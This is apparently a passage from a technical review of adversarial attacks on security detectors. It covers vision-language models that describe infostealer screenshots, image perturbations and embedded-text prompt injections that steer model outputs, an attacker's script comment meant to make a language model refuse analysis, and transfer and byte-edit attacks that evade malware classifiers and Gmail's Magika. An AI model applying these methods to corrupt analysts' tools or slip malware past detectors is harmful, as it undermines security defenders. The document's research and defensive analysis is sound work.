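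Updating the reference list would not help with pages that have no recognisable logo. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) argues that a brand's appearance is a durable clue because phishers have a strong incentive to copy it faithfully. However, it concedes that a generic login form without a logo gives a visual detector little evidence.

Phishing pages written by language models often lack the brand's logo. *PhishGen* (2026) tested such pages and found that 84.4% of the valid sites reproduced the brand's text, but only 18.2% reproduced its logo. Phishpedia flagged 15.5% of the valid sites, slightly below the share with a matching logo. The effect was strongest for the bank Wells Fargo. More than 95% of the sites that commercial and open-source models generated for it were valid, but these sites almost never reproduced the logo, and Phishpedia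 detected hardly any of them.

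## Vision-language models that read infection screenshots

Analysts use infection screenshots to trace how malware got onto a computer, whereas phishing detectors use screenshots to warn visitors. If analysts can identify the web page or file that tricked the victim, they can report it before it infects more computers.

### The Aurora study

Ruellan, Clay and Ascoli (2025), in *LLM-Based Identification of Infostealer Infection Vectors from Screenshots*, counted 62 million stealer logs held by the security company Flare. About a quarter contained an infection screenshot, but the share was 63% for the Aurora infostealer and only 3% for LummaC2.

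In a study published in July 2025, researchers gave gpt-4o-mini 1,000 Aurora screenshots. They told the model where the screenshots came from and had it describe each one under fixed headings, including file names, web addresses, open browser tabs and anything suspicious. One screenshot showed a window with a prompt for an antivirus licence key, next to a YouTube video offering a cracked version of the same program. The model described both and identified the video's download link. It also wrongly listed two phrases as web addresses.

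The descriptions yielded 337 usable web addresses, of which 117 were YouTube videos and 65 were file-hosting services, link shorteners and similar platforms. They also yielded 1,007 file names, of which Ruellan and colleagues kept the 246 that the model had flagged as suspicious and that were more distinctive than names such as "Setup.exe". According to Hackfest's *Hackers Dropping Mid-Heist Selfies* (2025), the programme entry for a talk on the project, 247 of the addresses looked like possible sources of infection, but only 39 were still active.

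Two analysts scored the model's descriptions of 106 screenshots and agreed on a final score for each. The table leaves out screenshots to which a task did not apply, such as those with no browser open.

| Task | Complete | Partial | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the scene | 102 | 4 | 0 |
| Identifying files | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Spotting suspicious elements | 90 | 12 | 2 |
| Identifying browser tabs | 15 | 16 | 18 |

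The model found every tab in only 15 of 50 cases (the scores in the table add up to 49). When many tabs are open, the browser cuts off their titles, and the model often described the bookmarks instead. In 26 of the 34 cases where it missed tabs, the model still fully identified the suspicious element.

The scores measure how much of the screen the model described, not whether it copied each address correctly. A description with one wrong letter in a web address could therefore score well, even though the error would send an analyst to a dead page or someone else's site.

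### From single infections to campaigns

In *Tracking What Works*, Ruellan used the same method on 53,896 stealer logs, nearly all from June and July 2025, to group infections into campaigns. The language model described each infection in a short phrase, such as the name of the file the victim had downloaded, and added a web address if it found one. A clustering program then grouped similar phrases.

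The method identified 177 campaigns from 18,496 infections, all involving the ten brands that attackers imitated most often. To test it, Ruellan compiled lists of campaigns by hand for four of the brands. The method found 68% of the listed campaigns for the game Roblox, 79% for KMS (tools that activate Microsoft software without a licence), 83% for Grand Theft Auto and 89% for Adobe. Most of the campaigns it missed were small.

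These figures do not measure how accurately the model read the screenshots, because Ruellan compiled the lists from phrases the model had already extracted. Any misreading would affect both the lists and the program's results.

Such errors could matter most for software campaigns, which Ruellan defines by product and exact version. If the model misreads one digit in "Photoshop v25.3.1.122", the infection ends up in the wrong campaign. If it leaves out the version, the program ignores the infection. An attacker who could cause either error often enough might make a large campaign look like several small ones, or hide it.

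The screenshots also limit what the model can find. Only 84 of the 128 software campaigns came with a web address, compared with 44 of the 49 gaming campaigns. Ruellan suggests this is partly because many software screenshots show only a fake installer, not the page it came from. *StealerLens* (Bilodeau and Ruellan, 2026) describes another Flare tool that also reads other parts of the log, such as the browser history.

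### Who could alter the picture

Ruellan and colleagues argue that screenshot analysis has a "single point of failure" because malware authors could stop taking screenshots. Their argument leaves out the possibility that the malware still takes a screenshot, but one that misleads the model. No published study appears to have tested adversarial images against this method, so the account below is based on reasoning about who controls the pixels.

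The malware's author has the most control over the screenshot because the malware takes it and can change any pixel before sending the file. The malware can also omit the screenshot or take it too late to show anything useful. Attackers can already choose the delay, and some screenshots show only an empty desktop.

An adversarial perturbation would take a lot more work than these options. Its main advantage is that the criminals could still use the picture. Ruellan and colleagues suggest that they may have introduced screenshots to see which lures worked. Analysts might also be less suspicious of a normal-looking picture than of a missing one.

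Every victim's screen is different, so the malware would have to calculate a new perturbation for each screenshot or add a fixed pattern that works on almost any screen. The malware's author also lacks access to the weights of gpt-4o-mini, and would have to develop the perturbation on another model and rely on it transferring.

The designer of a lure page or fake installer controls only part of the screen. The victim decides how large the window is, what overlaps it and what else is open. The display can also change the pixels. *WebInject* (2025), an attack on AI agents that use a web browser, shows that screenshots on two monitors differ from the page's original pixel values. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) points out that WebInject assumes full knowledge of the model and control of the whole page.

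*MIP against Agent* (2025) is closer to the lure designer's situation because its perturbations occupy part of the screen and are meant to work with unfamiliar layouts and questions. But the target is again an agent that operates a computer, so the attack is meant to trigger harmful actions, whereas a lure designer would want to corrupt a model's description of the screenshot.

The lure also has to persuade the victim, so its designer can't simply remove the word "Photoshop" from an installer window. An analyst can use the word to identify the product the attackers were imitating, but it also convinces the victim to continue.

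Some attackers are already trying to interfere with AI analysis. In 2026, ESET described a malicious script from an attack on a target in Ukraine. It contained a comment intended to make a language model refuse to examine the rest of the file. Because the comment was text in a program rather than a change to an image, it is stronger evidence that attackers want to interfere with AI analysis than that they can do so by altering images. Bilodeau and Ruellan restrict StealerLens to verified security professionals, partly because criminals could use it to learn how to make their logs harder to analyse.

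### How a changed pixel becomes a changed sentence

Many vision-language models have a small network, the projector, between the image encoder and the language model. It converts the encoder's lists of numbers into the form that the language model uses for words. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (Santillana, 2026) describes a small model of this kind for security screenshots. The model's first version divides a 384×384 image into a 27×27 grid of patches. The encoder produces a list of 1,152 numbers for each of the 729 patches, and the projector converts each list into a new list of 2,048 numbers.

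The language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, express the probability of a whole answer as a product. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*P*(answer) = ∏ᵢ *P*(*tᵢ* | *x*, *q*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁)

where *x* is the picture, *q* the question and *tᵢ* the *i*th token. Each token depends on the picture and on all the tokens before it. An attacker who knows the weights can trace these probabilities back through the language model, projector and encoder to the pixels, just as with a classifier.

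Forcing an exact answer is harder than changing a classifier's label because the attacker has to control many tokens in a row. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 95%, the probability of the whole answer is 36%. Disrupting an answer is easier, since one early mistake can affect everything after it. A model that begins by calling a code editor a web browser will probably go on to describe tabs and web addresses.

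Wang and colleagues first tried to force exact answers with PGD and failed. They then wrote each attacked pixel as

*x*\* = *l* + *σ*(*z*) · (*u* − *l*)

where *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values that the budget allows, and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) always lies between 0 and 1. For a pixel of 0.30 and a budget of 8/255, *l* is about 0.269 and *u* about 0.331. The search can choose any number for *z* without breaking the limit, much as Carlini and Wagner used tanh to keep pixels between black and white. This avoids PGD's projection step, which Wang and colleagues partly blame for its failure.

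An attacker can also target the encoder instead of the language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) takes this approach and gives an example in which a model mistakes a military tank for an ambulance. If the encoder's output represents the wrong object, the language model is unlikely to correct the error.

### Three kinds of wrong answer

The mildest result of an attack is a missed detail, such as a file name missing from an otherwise correct description. This is hard to notice because nothing else in the answer looks wrong. Wang and colleagues tested a similar error on 518 photographs by asking four open models whether the picture contained an object that was in fact there. The models wrongly said no at most 6.7% of the time without an attack, and at least 98.9% of the time under an attack with a budget of 4/255.

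Models also get details wrong without any attack, especially long strings of characters. Santillana estimated that the first encoder preserved enough information to read about 61% of the characters in an eight-character memory address. If errors are independent, the chance of reading the whole address is 0.61⁸, or 1.9%, and the model never read one correctly. With a different encoder and projector, it read 81% of the addresses correctly. An attacker who targets web addresses or version numbers may only have to make an existing weakness slightly worse.

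In a more serious result, the model mistakes the kind of screen or invents much of its content. An analyst who opened the screenshot would probably notice, but in a collection of 50,000 logs few people would look, and the campaign program would receive a useless phrase.

An attacker gains most by choosing the exact text the model outputs. A false web address could lead analysts to investigate a harmless site, and a false product name could lead them to attribute the infection to someone else's campaign. Wang and colleagues tried to make the models output exact sentences in 500 combinations of picture, question and target text, and they report success in about 90% of cases across the four models. Two of the models have identical scores on four of the five questions, which may be a copying error. The attack requires full knowledge of the model, transfers poorly to other models and becomes harder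 as the target text gets longer.

### VisInject: many disturbed answers, few injected phrases

A success rate that counts every changed answer would combine all three outcomes. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) separately measured how often an attack disturbed the answer and how often it inserted the attacker's content. Their seven test pictures were four screenshots or documents (a code editor, a web page, a chat window and a scanned bill) and three photographs (a dog, a cat and a person).

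They chose seven target phrases, including "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number". For each phrase, they used two to four open models to calculate an image that would make the models produce the phrase in response to many different questions. They then used a second, ready-made network to turn this image into faint noise, with a budget of 16/255, and added the noise to the test pictures.

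The noise depended on the phrase and the models but not on the picture it was added to. This makes the experiment more relevant to infection screenshots than the attack by Wang and colleagues, which calculates a new perturbation for each picture. Malware that added a fixed pattern to every screenshot would face the same difficulty as VisInject.

Liu and Lao then asked 15 ordinary questions, such as "Describe this image", about each clean and attacked image. They tested each set of two, three or four models on its own images, which gave 7 × 7 × (2 + 3 + 4) × 15 = 6,615 pairs of answers.

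They counted an answer as disturbed if its text was less than 85% similar to the original. Because different wording can carry the same meaning, they also used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge whether the content had changed substantially. The same judge checked for the target phrase or anything related to it. They compared the judge with Claude Opus 4.7 on 110 pairs and found substantial agreement, although they misleadingly call Claude a "human labeller".

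| Model | Pairs | Wording changed | Content substantially changed | Any target-related content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,205 | 100% | 79.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 735 | 100% | 56.2% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 1,470 | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.6% |
| BLIP-2 | 2,205 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 6,615 | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.8% |

Only 50 attacked answers contained any target-related content. The judge rated 31 of these as weak matches, 17 as partial and 2 as confirmed. The totals understate the attack's effect on the more vulnerable models, because a third of the pairs come from BLIP-2. Excluding BLIP-2, the content changed substantially in 70% of pairs, but target-related content still appeared in only 1.1%.

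Both confirmed cases involved the web address and Qwen2.5-VL. Liu and Lao describe one in detail, in which the model was asked for all the text in a picture of Python code in an editor. It transcribed the code from the clean picture, but for the attacked picture it described a web browser and gave the address "http://www.example.com".

This is weaker evidence of control than it seems, because that address is a standard placeholder in documentation. A model that mistakes the screen for a browser might produce it without any steering. An unusual address would have been a better test.

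The partial matches raise a similar doubt. When the target was "tell me your card number", one model described the shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and bank details. A confused model might invent these details for any bill.

Liu and Lao conclude that injection works best when the picture already contains something similar to the target, such as text that looks like an address or account details. Their strongest examples support this, but the overall counts do not show a general advantage for screenshots. Of the 50 matches, the bill produced 13, the code editor 11, the web page 5 and the chat window none, while the dog and the person produced 8 each and the cat 5. The rate was 0.77% for screenshots and documents and 0.74% for photographs.

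They also report that the share of answers the attack changed rose from 50% when it was calculated on two models to 66% with three and 75% with four. The make-up of the test explains this increase, because BLIP-2, whose answers never changed, accounted for half the pairs with two models, a third with three and a quarter with four.

It is unclear why BLIP-2 was unaffected. It shrinks the picture and compresses it into 32 vectors before the language model receives it, which may remove the perturbation. The network that generates the noise may also work poorly against this design. Liu and Lao did not test either explanation. An unchanged result in all 2,205 pairs is unusual enough to justify checking the experiment for a fault.

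The low injection rate applies to this attack, not to vision-language models in general. Wang and colleagues could force chosen text because they optimised each picture against a known model, whereas the ready-made network in VisInject seems to lose much of the target phrase. VisInject suggests that malware adding a fixed pattern to unfamiliar screens could much more realistically disrupt the model's description than control its wording. It is uncertain whether even disruption would work on gpt-4o-mini, since all four models in the experiment were small and the attackers knew their weights.

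### Instructions in plain text

Vision-language models can read words in a picture and may treat them as instructions, so an attacker may be able to influence a model's answer without a perturbation. *Clouding the Mirror*, from February 2026, tested this weakness in phishing detection with 2,000 imitation login pages containing embedded messages. The models received each page's code, screenshot and address. With a simple prompt, the attack succeeded on 39.9% of pages for GPT-5 and 84.7% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures count refusals and unusable answers as successes, since either can stop an automatic detector from working.

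The most effective messages offered an innocent explanation for the page, such as a training exercise. Messages hidden in the page's code generally worked better than those on the visible page. This limits what we can infer about infection screenshots from the main result, because screenshots do not show the code.

In a smaller but more relevant test, the models received only screenshots containing faint text and had to name the brand or decide whether the page asked for a password. The attack succeeded in between 1 and 10 of 40 cases, depending on the model and task.

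Models with better vision were more likely to read the faint messages, which made them easier to mislead this way. The same could happen with infection screenshots. A model that reads browser tabs more reliably than gpt-4o-mini did would give analysts more leads, but it would also read more of any text an attacker had written there.

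## Why some perturbations transfer between models

An attacker who cannot see inside a detector (the target) can train or download a similar model (the surrogate), compute a perturbation on it, and try the result on the target. The perturbation transfers if the target also misclassifies the perturbed input. Transfer rates vary widely, and much of the variation is due to how similar the two models' gradients are.

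### The angle between two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by the target's loss on the attacked input. For a small perturbation *δ*, that loss is approximately

*J*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *J*(*x*) + *δ* · *g*

where *g* is the target's gradient with respect to the pixels, and *δ* · *g* is the sum of the products of matching entries. The attacker doesn't know *g* and has to use the surrogate's gradient, *ĝ*. Suppose the budget *ε* limits the overall length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared changes). The best step on the surrogate then has length *ε* and points along *ĝ*, so *δ* = *ε* · *ĝ*/‖*ĝ*‖. Putting this into the formula shows that the target's loss rises by

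*ε* · (*ĝ* · *g*)/‖*ĝ*‖ = *ε* · ‖*g*‖ · cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. For an attacker with full knowledge of the target, the gradients are identical, the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by *ε* · ‖*g*‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the move to another model.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the perturbation budget is 0.1, and the target's gradient is (12, 5), which has length 13. A white-box attack steps along this gradient and raises the target's loss by 0.1 × 13 = 1.3, the maximum. A surrogate with gradient (4, 3) points in nearly the same direction. Its dot product with the target's gradient is 48 + 15 = 63 and its length is 5, so a step along it raises the target's loss by 0.1 × 63/5 = 1.26, or 97% of the maximum. If the surrogate's gradient is instead (3, −7), the dot product is only 36 − 35 = 1 and the length is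 about 7.6. A step along this gradient raises the target's loss by only 0.013, or 1% of the maximum, even though it might fool the surrogate completely.

FGSM limits the change to each pixel separately and uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so its effect on the target depends on how many of those signs match the target's gradient. In the earlier example of a linear detector with 50,176 pixels, a white-box attack with a budget of 0.01 shifted the score by 0.50. If all weights are of similar size and the surrogate gives the right sign for 60% of the pixels, the other 40% of the changes work against the attacker, and the shift falls to 20% of the maximum, or 0.10. Even a poor surrogate with 52% of the signs right produces a shift of 0.02, about nine times the typical effect of random noise of the same size, although the attacker may need a larger budget.

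This explanation assumes that the loss is nearly linear between the original image and the perturbed one, so it is unreliable when an attack changes pixel values by a large fraction of the greyscale range.

### What makes a surrogate useful

The formula contains the length of the target's gradient and the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. Demontis and colleagues add the stability of the surrogate, which is how much its loss would change if the attacker trained it on another sample of the same kind of data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may find a peak in the loss that exists only in that surrogate.

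They tested these ideas on handwritten 8s and 9s. The surrogates and targets had separate training sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker never queried the target. They compared a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each type of model. Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training data, usually by penalising large weights, and so produces smoother functions.

Smoother models were harder to attack and, on average, made better surrogates. Smooth surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it. The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients predicted how close the transferred attack came to the white-box one. The drawback for the attacker was that fooling smooth surrogates took larger and more visible changes.

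The main findings also held for Android malware, which the models classified using 5,000 yes-or-no features. To avoid breaking an app, the attacker could add up to 30 features but remove none. Random forests were much more robust on the Android apps, where the attack changed few features, than on the digits, where small perturbations crafted against most other models fooled them. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel will cross some such threshold in most trees.

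Attacks also transfer better when they go well past the surrogate's decision boundary, because the target's boundary may lie slightly further away. Raising *κ* in the Carlini-Wagner attack provides this margin.

### Patterns that many models learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained models often have related gradients because the training data contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let a feature *f* be any number calculated from the image *x*. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if perturbations within the budget can make that average negative. Ordinary training rewards a model for using such features, and models trained on similar data are likely to find the same ones.

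"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph was perturbed until a network mistook it for another class, then relabelled as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with dogs marked as cats. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures correctly labelled 63.3% of ordinary test photographs when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when every class was always given the same wrong label, which made the visible content misleading. Guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs.

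Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on a dataset of this kind made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred most often to the designs that learned most from this dataset. Five designs is a small sample, but Ilyas and colleagues also cite a consistent result by Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that did not transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. Nakkiran's result also shows that some adversarial examples do not depend on shared patterns.

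*Defense That Attacks* (2025) complicates this account. It finds that surrogates produce more transferable attacks if they have had adversarial training, which is supposed to reduce a model's reliance on brittle patterns. The paper attributes this to such models relying on visually meaningful regions, which other models use too. Attacks seem to transfer through features that models share, whether or not those features are brittle.

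For byte images, this reasoning implies that published transfer rates may be too high. Researchers often train both models on Malimg or BIG 2015, so both can learn the same quirks of the same old malware families, and many classifiers also start from the same public weights trained on photographs. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended strongly on the pair of models. A shared network design mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. An outsider who doesn't know a commercial detector's design, pretraining or training data can expect their own model to match it less closely.

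### Crowded networks

A more recent theory, proposed by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, places the cause inside the network. Networks often represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions. Seven concepts cannot all have perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space, so evidence for one also counts slightly for or against others. An attacker can combine many of these small side effects to change the network's output.

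One experiment trained small networks on an artificial task in which the crowding of concepts into limited dimensions could be controlled. When the inputs were unrelated, each network arranged its concepts differently and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. The rate was 33% when some inputs tended to occur in pairs, and 98% when correlations across all the inputs forced every network into nearly the same arrangement. When the networks had enough dimensions for every concept, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, even on the network for which they were computed.

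Stevinson and colleagues also found that the overlap between classes predicted the pattern of attacks on vision transformers trained on photographs, and that networks from different training runs developed similar overlaps. But their transfer rates come only from the artificial task. The researchers conclude that crowding is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) supports the causal link with experiments on toy models and a ResNet18.

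Strong regularisation can reduce the number of dimensions that a network effectively uses, so crowding may matter even in a classifier with 512 internal dimensions and only Malimg's 25 families to separate. In one of the transformers, which had ten classes, the number fell from 384 to about 6. Regularisation also shortens the gradients that an attacker exploits, so it may have two opposing effects. Stevinson and colleagues measured how it changed the pattern of attacks, not how often they succeeded, so the net effect is unclear.

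Models with matching outputs can still differ internally, so an attack on one model's internal representations may not transfer to the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that give the same answer to every input but whose internal representations differ by a random rotation. Any perturbation of the input affects both equally. If the attacker instead perturbs one network's internal representation and applies the same change to the other's, the share of the effect that carries over is again a cosine. With *H* dimensions, its average size is about √(2/(π*H*)), or 3.5% for 512 dimensions, and the change is as likely to help the target as to harm it.

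Gupta and colleagues attribute two earlier studies' failure to transfer image attacks between vision-language models to how these models process pictures. A picture reaches the language model only through the image encoder and projector, so perturbing it acts much like changing the internal representation. This is partly an analogy, because pixels are ordinary input to the model as a whole. In their experiments, image attacks did transfer between vision-language models with closely aligned representations. A malware author who wanted to mislead a model that reads infection screenshots would therefore need a surrogate that represents pictures in a similar way, and one that only gives similar descriptions might not be enough.

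### The same byte in different pictures

Byte images add another source of mismatch because two detectors can convert the same file into different images. Counting from zero, byte 100,000 falls at row 195, column 160 in an image 512 pixels wide, but at row 97, column 672 in one 1,024 pixels wide.

Resizing removes part of this difference. Suppose the file has 1,048,576 bytes and both converters shrink the picture to 224×224. The byte is then in row 21 of both pictures, because the row depends on how far through the file the byte is. But its column is 70 in one and 147 in the other. A perturbation that brightens a long stretch of the file would produce a similar horizontal band in both pictures, but a perturbation that relies on the arrangement of neighbouring pixels would not carry over from one picture to the other. For example, if an attacker draws a vertical line at width 512 by changing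 every 512th byte, a converter that uses width 500 turns it into a diagonal, because each changed byte lands 12 columns further right than the last.

The edit can also change the image's width. Under Nataraj's rule, a file just under 1,000 kB gets a narrower image than one just over. Adding a few kilobytes could therefore rearrange every row in the target's image while leaving the rows in a fixed-width surrogate's image as they were.

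Truncation can make transfer impossible. A detector that reads only the first 50,176 bytes has a gradient of zero for byte 100,000 and for anything appended to a file longer than its limit, so changes there fail however well they work on the surrogate. Transfer from the truncating detector to one that resizes the whole file can also be limited. Changes to the first 50,176 bytes can affect the truncating detector's whole picture, but those bytes fill only the top 11 of 224 rows in a resized picture of a 1,048,576-byte file.

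The resizing method also affects transfer. Changing a single spare byte may work on a surrogate that averages blocks of bytes but have no effect on a target that uses nearest-neighbour resizing, which probably copies a different byte from the block.

Most pixel-space experiments avoid these problems because the researchers give both models the same converted image. Their transfer rates therefore reflect differences between the models but not the differences between converters that a malware author also faces.

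### Transfer between byte-image detectors

Liu and colleagues tested whether the pictures from their ATMPA attack also fooled detectors other than the intended one. In the table, each row is the intended detector and each column the detector that received the pictures:

| Intended detector | Convolutional network | Support vector machine | Random forest | Network with wavelets | Vector machine with wavelets | Forest with wavelets |
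|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 57.8% | 86.3% | 88.5% | 54.2% | 75.6% |
| Support vector machine | 64.5% | 100% | 75.5% | 54.2% | 85.7% | 64.5% |
| Random forest | 81.5% | 45.6% | 100% | 67.9% | 48.2% | 88.7% |

The abstract gives an average transfer rate of 74.1%, but the 15 results between different detectors average only 69%. Including the three cases in which a detector was tested on images made to fool it raises the mean to 74.4%, so the published average probably counts them. Three of the four highest rates between different detectors involve a plain detector and its wavelet version. Without these three, the mean is 65%.

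It is unclear how Liu and colleagues obtained the results in the second and third rows. A random forest has no gradient to follow, and they say they generated their pictures with a neural network. They may have adjusted the strength of the attack until it fooled the intended detector, which would explain the 100% rates.

The support vector machine was the hardest to fool with images made for another type of detector. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because convolutional networks and random forests both work through a hierarchy of steps, unlike the support vector machine. The thresholds that Demontis and colleagues found in their trees suggest a simpler reason for the forest's weakness. Byte images contain many zeros, so trees may well split on values just above zero, and any attack that alters most of the pixels would cross those thresholds. This doesn't explain why images made for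 the forest fooled the convolutional network 81.5% of the time.

The size of the perturbations makes all these rates hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues do not report *ε* for this table, but elsewhere they needed values of 0.4 to 0.6 for FGSM to succeed almost every time. Changes that large can erase much of the original picture, so two detectors may both fail without sharing any subtle weakness. A test with random noise of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the gradient.

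Khormali and colleagues ran a different kind of transfer test in *COPYCAT*. They gave the malware, with a harmless program appended, to a second network that had three fully connected layers of 64 units instead of convolutional layers.

| Size of the added program | Labelled benign, first network | Labelled benign, second network | All errors, first network | All errors, second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
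| 1.2 MB | 56.1% | 23.7% | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| 1.4 MB | 37.8% | 18.1% | 90.2% | 72.4% |
| 3.5 MB | 63.0% | 42.3% | 89.3% | 66.0% |
| 4.4 MB | 73.5% | 34.4% | 98.9% | 89.3% |

The reported evasion rate on the second network was up to 89.3%, but more than half of the malware in that test was still classified as malware, but in the wrong family. Only 34.4% passed as benign, less than half the rate on the first network.

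Results on the first network also poorly predicted which program would work best on the second. For Windows malware, the best program was the 4.4 MB one on the first network and the 3.5 MB one on the second. For malware on connected devices, programs of 3.6 and 11.5 MB had nearly equal success rates on the first network, at 95.5% and 96.5%, but 36.75% and 80% on the second.

The test did not use gradients to choose these programs, so it provides little evidence for or against the theories above. It shows how two networks respond to the same crude edit when given the same images.

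### Does PGD fit the surrogate too closely?

PGD usually beats FGSM on the surrogate, the model whose gradients it follows. Its many steps may also fit peculiarities of the surrogate that the target lacks, much as a model can overfit its training data. If so, PGD's perturbations could work less well than FGSM's on the target.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a limit on how badly an attack can perform against unseen targets. The limit depends on how well the attack works on the surrogates, how quickly that success fades when the attacked image changes slightly, and how much the targets differ from the surrogates. The guarantee is therefore weaker for an attack at a sharp peak of the surrogate's loss than for one in a broad, flat region. However, *RobustBlack* (2024) notes conflicting experimental results on whether attacks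 in flat regions transfer better.

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attribute FGSM's advantage over PGD in a test on Windows malware to overfitting. Their target was a random forest that judged files by 30 numbers, such as file size, the number of sections and the randomness of the bytes, rather than by images. The surrogate was a small neural network trained to copy the forest's answers. PGD took ten steps, each a quarter of the budget. The budget applied to standardised features, so an *ε* of 0.1 lets a feature change by a tenth of its standard deviation.

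| *ε* | FGSM success | PGD success | Size of PGD's change relative to FGSM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 0.79 |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 0.77 |

FGSM did better at all eight budgets tested, five of which are shown in the table. These rates include the forest's ordinary mistakes. The forest misclassified 11.8% of the unaltered files, so FGSM added only about seven percentage points at the smallest budget.

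PGD's changes were also 21% smaller on average over the eight budgets, because PGD did not push every feature to the limit. This accounts for a good part of FGSM's lead. At a budget of 0.10, PGD's changes were about as large as FGSM's would be at 0.078. FGSM succeeded 38.9% of the time at 0.075, so its lead shrinks from nine points to about three when the changes are nearly equal in size. Size does not explain FGSM's lead at the top of the range, where PGD at 0.20 made changes about as large as FGSM's at 0.15 but succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% for FGSM.

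Overfitting could explain the rest of the gap, but the paper's figures do not show it. If PGD had overfit, it would have done better than FGSM on the surrogate and worse on the target. Alevcan and colleagues do not list the success rates on the surrogate, but they do give a transfer score, which is the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the surrogate. Dividing each target rate by its score gives a surrogate rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget. This conflicts with their statement that the rate rose with the budget, and they may have divided by one fixed number throughout. Either way, the scores provide no evidence that PGD fooled the surrogate more often than FGSM did.

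Another explanation is that FGSM probably crosses more of the forest's thresholds, because it moves nearly every feature by the full budget, while PGD moves some by less. The reported statistical significance does not help decide between these explanations. The tests treat the eight budgets as separate evidence, although all the results come from the same files and the same two models.

An experiment with photographs supports the overfitting explanation better. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) attacked CIFAR-10 pictures using the convolutional network VGG16 as the surrogate. PGD reduced VGG16's accuracy from 98% to about 1%, and FGSM reduced it to about 18%. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 90% to about 83% under PGD and to about 77% under FGSM. If PGD overfits to the surrogate, it should do better than FGSM there and worse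 on the target, as it did here.

The evidence still comes from one surrogate and a single run. PGD's changes may have been smaller here too. Hsain and colleagues report almost the same average similarity between original and attacked images for both attacks, which would suggest otherwise, but it is unclear what they measured. Their value of 0.83 at a budget of 8/255 is far too low for such small changes to ordinary pixel values.

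The attacks were also tested on simpler classifiers that take histograms of edge directions in each part of the picture instead of pixels. FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 comparisons, and at a budget of 4/255 the classifiers lost between 17% and 59% of their accuracy to it. Nataraj's original malware classifier also reduces a picture to fixed measurements of edges and textures, so a perturbation computed on a neural network might transfer to it as well. FGSM is worth trying in a test of this even if PGD fails.

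## Transfer attacks on deployed and commercial models

Companies rarely publish the models inside their security products, so an outsider usually has to attack a surrogate. Google, however, publicly released Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, and also used it in Gmail's malware scanning. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked it with the Gmail team's permission. Magika reads a file as a sequence of bytes rather than as an image, but the study is relevant here because few others have measured how well an attack on a copy works against a model in production.

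### How a wrong file type weakens the scan

Running every scanner on every attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail first checks for signatures of known malware, then uses Magika to identify the file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the PDF goes to a scanner that doesn't specialise in PDFs and may find nothing. The attacker can avoid the harder task of fooling the PDF scanner.

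Magika examines only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. The attack uses the gradient to find the most influential of these bytes, tries different values for them, keeps the change that misleads Magika most, and repeats. Its budget limits the number of bytes changed, not the size of each change.

Nasr and colleagues tested the attack on 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised. Changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, but some of those edits would have broken the file. For seven common formats, they then edited only places that don't affect what the file does, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. With this restriction, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time.

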